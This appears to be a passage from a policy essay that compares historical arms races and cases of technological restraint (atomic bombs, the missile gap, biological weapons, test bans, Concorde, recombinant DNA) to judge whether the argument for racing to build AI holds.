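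Germany, by contrast, kept its nuclear work at the scale of research. Its leaders had concluded before 1943 that they would probably not manage to build a bomb, according to the Nuclear Museum's *The Race for the Bomb*. A reactor needs a material that slows neutrons, and German scientists wrongly ruled out graphite. They relied instead on heavy water from a plant in Norway, which the Allies repeatedly sabotaged.

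Szilard persuaded the physicist Enrico Fermi not to publish his results on graphite. This secrecy may have helped keep the Germans from finding the error in their own measurement, but Soviet scientists published a correct measurement in 1940 and the Germans apparently overlooked it.

Ord is surprised that Britain and the United States spied so little on a German atomic bomb programme they feared so much. British intelligence nevertheless concluded by the end of 1943 that the programme was going nowhere. Groves replied in January 1944 that he could not accept this as final while any contrary evidence remained unexplained. An American mission that searched captured laboratories reached the same conclusion in November 1944, but Groves waited for further confirmation until the spring of 1945. Joseph Rotblat was the only scientist to leave Los Alamos once it was clear that there was no race.

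The premise that the rival will not stop was false for most of the Manhattan Project. Compton's fear was reasonable in 1942, when the Allies knew little about the German work. By 1944 Groves was asking for proof that no German bomb project existed, which intelligence agencies can almost never provide about a secretive rival. A government that requires such proof will keep racing until the war is over.

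The race against Germany also helped the Soviet Union. Soviet spies obtained much of the American design, and Stalin expanded his own programme as soon as Hiroshima had proved that a bomb would work. Before then, governments had hesitated because they might spend a fortune and get no weapon. Ord compares their decision to an auction in which every bidder pays but a bidder who offers too little gets nothing. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949. An AI developer gives its rivals similar help when it shows that an expensive new training method works, even if it publishes no details.

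### The missile gap

The Soviet Union tested an intercontinental missile in August 1957 and launched the first satellite, Sputnik, in October. American officials feared that the Soviets would soon have enough missiles to destroy the American bomber force on the ground. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, encouraged the fear. He announced in February 1959 that his country had organised mass production of these missiles, and CIA analysts accepted the claim.

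In February 1960 the American intelligence agencies forecast that the Soviet Union would have between 140 and 200 launchers by mid-1961. It had four, according to the CIA history *Closing the Missile Gap* (Parkinson and Potter, 1975). The Air Force forecast 640 for mid-1963, and the true number was 91.

The analysts knew the Soviets were still testing their first long-range missile and inferred that they would deploy it widely. But the missile was too cumbersome, because its fuel could not stay in the tanks for long and each launch site needed a great deal of equipment. An intelligence estimate of September 1961, which appears in the State Department's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961), concluded that Soviet leaders had probably decided in about 1958 to build only a few and wait for a better design.

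The armed services also had an interest in the answer. The Air Force, which would operate most of the American missiles, gave the highest estimates of the Soviet force, while the Army and Navy, which competed with it for money, gave the lowest. Parkinson and Potter write that the 36 dissenting footnotes in the 1960 estimate supported the short-term interests of the individual services. The Army and Navy turned out to be nearly right, but not because they had better evidence.

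Better information ended the dispute. In May 1960 the Soviets shot down an American U-2 spy plane before it could photograph two suspected missile sites. Satellites began returning usable pictures that August. In 1961 Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet colonel spying for the West, told the CIA that the missile gap was a hoax. The September 1961 estimate put the Soviet force at 10 to 25 launchers, compared with about 40 for the United States. The Air Force still insisted that there had been about 50 Soviet launchers.

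The CIA's *What was the Missile Gap?* calls the earlier estimates "reasonable, although erroneous". Haydn Belfield and a co-author are more critical in *Why policymakers should beware claims of new 'arms races'*, published in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. They argue that such fears can be overblown and costly, and warn against "suboptimal arming", a build-up that does not fit the actual threat.

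The Americans overestimated the Soviet missile force in 1961, but they were right to expect a large one eventually. By October 1963 the Soviet Union had 105 to 120 launchers in operation, according to the State Department, and by 1972 it had more than 1,500. Penkovsky had warned that it would eventually build many missiles. The United States had meanwhile built about 1,000, partly because of the imagined gap, and historians disagree over how far that build-up provoked the Soviet one. American analysts have also underestimated Soviet progress. In 1948 the CIA thought the Soviet Union would most probably get an atomic bomb in mid-1953, four years later than it did.

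Analysts know far more about Chinese AI than they knew about Soviet missiles, because they can test the models that Chinese companies release. But they could still misjudge China's intentions, as they misjudged the Soviet Union's in 1960. Test flights showed what the Soviet missile could do but not how many Khrushchev meant to build. Similarly, a model's test scores show what a company can do but not whether the Chinese government would pay for a race to superintelligence.

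### Biological weapons: a unilateral halt and a broken treaty

President Nixon renounced biological weapons on 25 November 1969 and ordered the military to destroy its stocks. He demanded nothing from the Soviet Union in return, although it had its own programme. His advisers thought that germs were too slow and unpredictable to be much use in battle, and that nuclear weapons already deterred an attack. They also expected a cheap weapon of mass destruction to help weaker enemies more than it helped the United States. This last argument could apply to some AI abilities, if rivals can copy them for a fraction of what the leader spent.

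The Biological Weapons Convention, which states began to sign in April 1972, bans developing, producing and stockpiling biological weapons. It does not provide for inspections. The Soviet Union had long opposed inspections, and the United States had less reason to insist on them after giving up its own biological weapons.

The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention and then expanded its weapons programme. Biopreparat, founded in 1973 or 1974, posed as a civilian producer of drugs and vaccines while it developed anthrax, plague and smallpox as weapons. Together with the military's own sites, it employed tens of thousands of people. Soviet leaders apparently assumed that the United States was cheating too.

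In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military laboratory in the city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and some Western scientists found that plausible. Vladimir Pasechnik, a senior Biopreparat scientist, defected to Britain in 1989 and described the Soviet biological weapons programme. President Yeltsin acknowledged it in 1992, after nearly two decades of deception.

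This case supports the first two premises of the race argument better than any other. The Soviet Union kept developing biological weapons after the United States gave them up, and it gained a long lead. Yet it never used them against the West, and the people they are known to have killed were mostly Soviet citizens. The United States still had its nuclear weapons, so P4, the premise that nothing cheaper than staying ahead would protect it, was false.

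Supporters of the race argument can reply that AI might defeat the nuclear deterrent. If it could, this case offers little reassurance, because the deterrent is what made Soviet cheating tolerable to the United States.

### Nuclear tests and missiles: limits that both sides could check

The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing nuclear weapons in November 1958, without a treaty. The Soviet Union resumed testing on 1 September 1961, two days after announcing that it would. It had prepared in secret, and it carried out more than 50 tests in about two months, including the largest nuclear explosion in history, at about 50 megatons. The United States resumed underground tests within two weeks but was not ready to test in the atmosphere until April 1962, because its laboratories had lost some of their readiness during the pause. A government that stops training AI models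 may therefore want to keep its staff and equipment ready to resume.

The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union had been negotiating a complete ban on nuclear tests, but could not agree on how to check for underground ones. Instruments could not reliably tell a small underground explosion from an earthquake, so the United States wanted to send inspectors to suspicious sites. By early 1963 it was asking for seven visits a year and the Soviet Union was offering three. That August the three countries signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty, which prohibited tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, where aircraft and sensors could detect them, but left out underground tests.

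The United States and the Soviet Union kept to the 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty with few lapses, and radioactive fallout declined. But they carried out more tests after the treaty than before it, nearly all underground. China and France did not sign. China tested its first bomb in 1964 and kept testing in the atmosphere until 1980. The treaty reduced a danger to everyone's health without requiring either side to stop improving its weapons, which helps explain why both accepted it.

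The missile agreements also began by limiting what each side could count from outside. In May 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to freeze their numbers of long-range missile launchers for five years. Each promised not to interfere with the other's satellites or hide launchers from them. The freeze did not limit warheads, so both countries kept fitting several to each missile and their arsenals grew. AI developers could similarly keep improving their methods under a cap on compute.

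A companion treaty restricted defences against missiles. In 1983 an American satellite photographed a huge radar near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia, where the treaty did not allow one. The Soviet government denied the violation for six years, then admitted it and agreed to tear the radar down. The radar was still unfinished when the United States found it, so the violation had not yet mattered.

Inspectors came later, under a 1987 treaty in which the United States and the Soviet Union destroyed 2,692 missiles of shorter range. American inspectors monitored the gate of a Soviet missile factory in Votkinsk for 13 years, and Soviet and then Russian inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. They could examine what left the factory but could not move freely inside it. The United States withdrew in 2019 after accusing Russia of building a forbidden missile. American officials also complained that the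 treaty left China free to build as many of the banned missiles as it liked.

Checking helped these limits last, but so did the size of the arsenals. Each side had enough warheads to destroy the other after suffering an attack, so hiding 20 missiles would have gained very little. An AI agreement would be more fragile if a few months of secret work could produce a decisive advantage.

### The airliner that rivals built first

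In June 1963 President Kennedy announced that the United States would build a supersonic airliner. Britain and France were already developing Concorde, the Soviet Union was planning the Tupolev Tu-144, and an American airline had just taken options on Concorde. Supporters warned that without it the country would lose jobs, exports and its lead in aviation. Airlines reserved more than 100 of the planes, which Boeing was to build. In March 1971, after the government had spent about $1 billion, Congress voted to end the funding. Opponents objected to the cost, the noise of sonic booms and possible damage to the ozone layer.

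After Congress stopped funding Boeing's supersonic airliner in 1971, Britain, France and the Soviet Union continued with theirs and put them into service. Concorde began carrying passengers in January 1976, but Britain and France built only 20, and only their own national airlines bought them. The Soviet Tu-144 carried passengers for about seven months. Boeing, which had laid off thousands of workers when the funding ended, sold more than 1,500 of its slower 747.

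Everything Congress had heard about the rivals was true, but it judged correctly that the prize was not worth the cost. P3, the premise that a rival's lead would be worse than the risk, was therefore false in this case. The members could not be sure of this when they voted. The rise in oil prices that badly hurt Concorde's prospects began later, in 1973. A supersonic airliner also gave its owner no power over other countries, so the case is better evidence against racing for prestige or exports than against racing for a military technology.

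### The halt on recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different species and insert it into bacteria. Some worried that they might create a microbe that spread cancer or resisted antibiotics. In July 1974 the Stanford biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to put off experiments that would give bacteria new genes for antibiotic resistance or toxins, or DNA from viruses that cause tumours.

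About 150 people, mostly scientists, met at Asilomar in California in February 1975. They agreed to resume most recombinant DNA research under precautions that matched the danger of each experiment, and to leave a few experiments undone. The American government issued rules in June 1976. No scientist is known to have broken the halt, although nobody was inspecting laboratories.

Scientists had little to gain by breaking the 1974 moratorium on some recombinant DNA experiments. Few laboratories had mastered the technique, and most depended on public grants and on journals that could refuse their papers. The halt had a clear purpose and lasted only about eight months. Scientists engineered the first bacteria to make human insulin in 1978. Many biologists later decided that they had exaggerated the danger, and the government relaxed its rules, so if the halt was a mistake, it did little harm.

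The Soviet Union founded Biopreparat at about the same time, partly to use the new genetic methods for weapons. The scientists' halt could not stop this, but it was too short to let the Soviets get ahead. AI companies are harder to restrain by such means, because the leading ones fund their own research and need not publish it.

### The cases compared

| Case | What people feared | What the rival was doing | Restraint | What anyone could check | Cost of restraint |
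|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic bomb, 1939–45 | Germany would get the bomb first | Small-scale research after 1942 | None | Very little until Allied troops arrived | None, since the Allies raced |
| Missile gap, 1957–61 | A Soviet first strike | Deploying four launchers by mid-1961 | None | Little before the satellites of August 1960 | None, since the US built up |
| Test moratorium, 1958–61 | Fallout and secret Soviet tests | Pausing, then preparing to resume | Parallel, without a treaty | Tests in the atmosphere, but not small underground ones | About seven months' delay in atmospheric tests |
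| US renunciation of biological weapons, 1969 | Uncontrollable weapons spreading to other states | Continuing | Unilateral | Almost nothing | Little, because the US had nuclear weapons |
| Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | Germ warfare | Expanding in secret | Agreed, then betrayed | Almost nothing | A long Soviet lead in these weapons |
| Partial Test Ban Treaty, 1963 | Fallout | Complying, and testing underground | Agreed | Tests everywhere except underground | Little |
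| Missile limits from 1972 | An unlimited build-up | Mostly complying | Agreed | Launchers, and later factories | Little, since each side kept its deterrent |
| US supersonic airliner, 1971 | Loss of jobs, exports and prestige | Building Concorde and the Tu-144 | Unilateral | Everything important, since the projects were public | Jobs, and $1 billion already spent |
| Recombinant DNA, 1974–75 | A dangerous microbe | Other laboratories paused, but Soviet weapons work did not | Agreed among scientists | Published work | About eight months |

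The limits that worked between governments covered things too large or too violent to hide, such as missile silos and explosions in the air, while the treaty that failed covered work that fits inside an ordinary vaccine factory. A data centre for training AI is hard to hide, like a silo, but research on better methods is easier to hide, like the work in a vaccine factory.

### Technologies that people resisted without a treaty

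Companies and governments sometimes leave a profitable technology alone without any agreement to do so. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* collects cases in which people could have expected to gain a great deal from a technology but did not pursue it because they were concerned about harm to others. Katja Grace (2022) had earlier argued in *Let's think about slowing down AI* that people who fear AI should at least consider trying to stop dangerous systems from being built, instead of only trying to build a safe one first.

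The group's researcher Jeffrey Heninger studied three technologies, which AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* summarises:

- Geoengineering would cool the planet, for example by spraying particles into the upper atmosphere. It might bring benefits of $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year for $1 billion to $10 billion, but climate scientists and activists have blocked even small experiments.
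- Nuclear power is illegal in some countries. In the United States, safety rules have made plants about ten times as expensive to build.
- Human challenge trials deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine. They might have brought COVID vaccines more than a month sooner, but ethics boards rarely allow them.

AI Impacts attributes much of this restraint to social norms. A company that had defied regulators and infected volunteers would have lost its standing among doctors, which might have hurt it more than any fine. Technologies that few people are allowed to use also improve slowly. Because fewer nuclear plants were built, for example, builders gained less experience and costs stayed high.

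The main weakness of this evidence, which the group acknowledges, is that it is unclear who would have profited from moving faster. The world would have benefited from earlier vaccines, but Pfizer might have earned little more. AI companies can charge for their models, so they face a stronger temptation to proceed. AI Impacts also points out that a norm that stops most nuclear plants removes most of the risk, because two plants are roughly twice as risky as one, whereas a single sufficiently powerful AI system might endanger everyone.

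The three technologies also provide little evidence about rivalry between states, because no government feared that an enemy would dominate it by building more power stations or infecting more volunteers. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* lists cases closer to the race argument, including chemical and biological weapons, but the group had not investigated them when it last changed the list in October 2023.

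Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), in *The future of AI is already written*, reject the idea that humanity can choose which technologies to have. They argue that restraint works when a substitute is available, as when countries give up nuclear power and burn coal or gas instead. For technologies with no substitute, they think the real test is nuclear weapons, which many countries built and kept stockpiling. They accept that human cloning looks like a counterexample but discount it because cloning would take decades to give anyone an advantage. The three run Mechanize, a company that aims to automate all work, so they benefit if people think resistance is pointless.

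Several of these cases are well explained by the idea that countries give up a technology when they have a substitute for it. Nixon gave up biological weapons because he had nuclear ones, and Congress gave up the supersonic airliner because ordinary airliners were good enough. The history of nuclear weapons fits this explanation only in part. In 1963 Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have the bomb in the 1970s, but only nine have it today. South Africa built six bombs and dismantled them. Many of the countries that held back were under American or Soviet protection, which was a kind of substitute. But all five great powers that won the Second World War had the bomb by 1964. The United States and China were two of those five, and their situation now is more like that of those powers than like South Africa's.

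Barnett and colleagues also cite inventions that several people made at once. Two inventors' lawyers filed papers for the telephone on the same day in 1876. Such cases are good evidence that ideas are hard to suppress, but weaker evidence about projects that need enormous factories. Ord notes that all five major powers of the Second World War attempted an atomic bomb, yet only the United States, working with Britain, had one by 1945. Barnett and colleagues concede that governments may be able to delay a technology or regulate its use, though not forgo it. A pause requires only a delay, so their argument is stronger against a permanent ban.

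Luke Drago, co-founder of Workshop Labs, replied on the Cosmos Institute's blog that people can steer which technologies arrive first. If he is right, a government could make a difference with AI by speeding up safety research or cyberdefence, even if it could not prevent more capable models for ever.

### How far the cases carry over to AI

Nine cases are too few to establish a rate. Somebody held back in seven of them, and even if none of the seven had ended badly, the true chance of a bad ending could still be as high as about 35% (at 95% confidence). That figure assumes the seven are a random sample, which they are not, because two of them concern the same weapons and writers usually choose famous cases that illustrate a point. Belfield looked for races that rested on a mistake, and AI Impacts looked for technologies that people resisted. Someone looking for failed restraint would choose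 the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which limited battleships until Japan pulled out. The limits lapsed at the end of 1936, five years before Japan attacked Pearl Harbor.

The outcomes also depended on luck. If the Soviet Union had used its biological weapons in a war, people would remember Nixon's decision very differently.

A more serious objection is that none of these technologies combined the commercial value and military power that people claim for AI. Biological weapons had no customers, and supersonic airliners offered no military power. In 1974 nobody had yet founded a company to sell the products of recombinant DNA. AI companies already earn billions of dollars, which gives them a reason to resist a halt and the money to lobby against one.

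The atomic bomb comes closest to the decisive advantage that some people expect from AI. The United States had a monopoly on it for four years, during which Stalin tightened his control of eastern Europe and blockaded West Berlin for almost a year. The monopoly did not let the United States dictate terms, partly because it had at most a few dozen bombs until 1948 and partly because American leaders were unwilling to use them for that purpose. So even a large lead in a revolutionary weapon may be worth less than it seems. But AI models can be copied much faster than bombs could be built, and another government might be less reluctant to use its advantage.

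No earlier technology sped up its own development in the way that AI might. A missile could not design a better missile, so a country that stopped for a year fell about a year behind and could work to catch up. If AI systems take over AI research, a country that stops for a year could fall much further behind, and none of the nine cases is a guide to how far.
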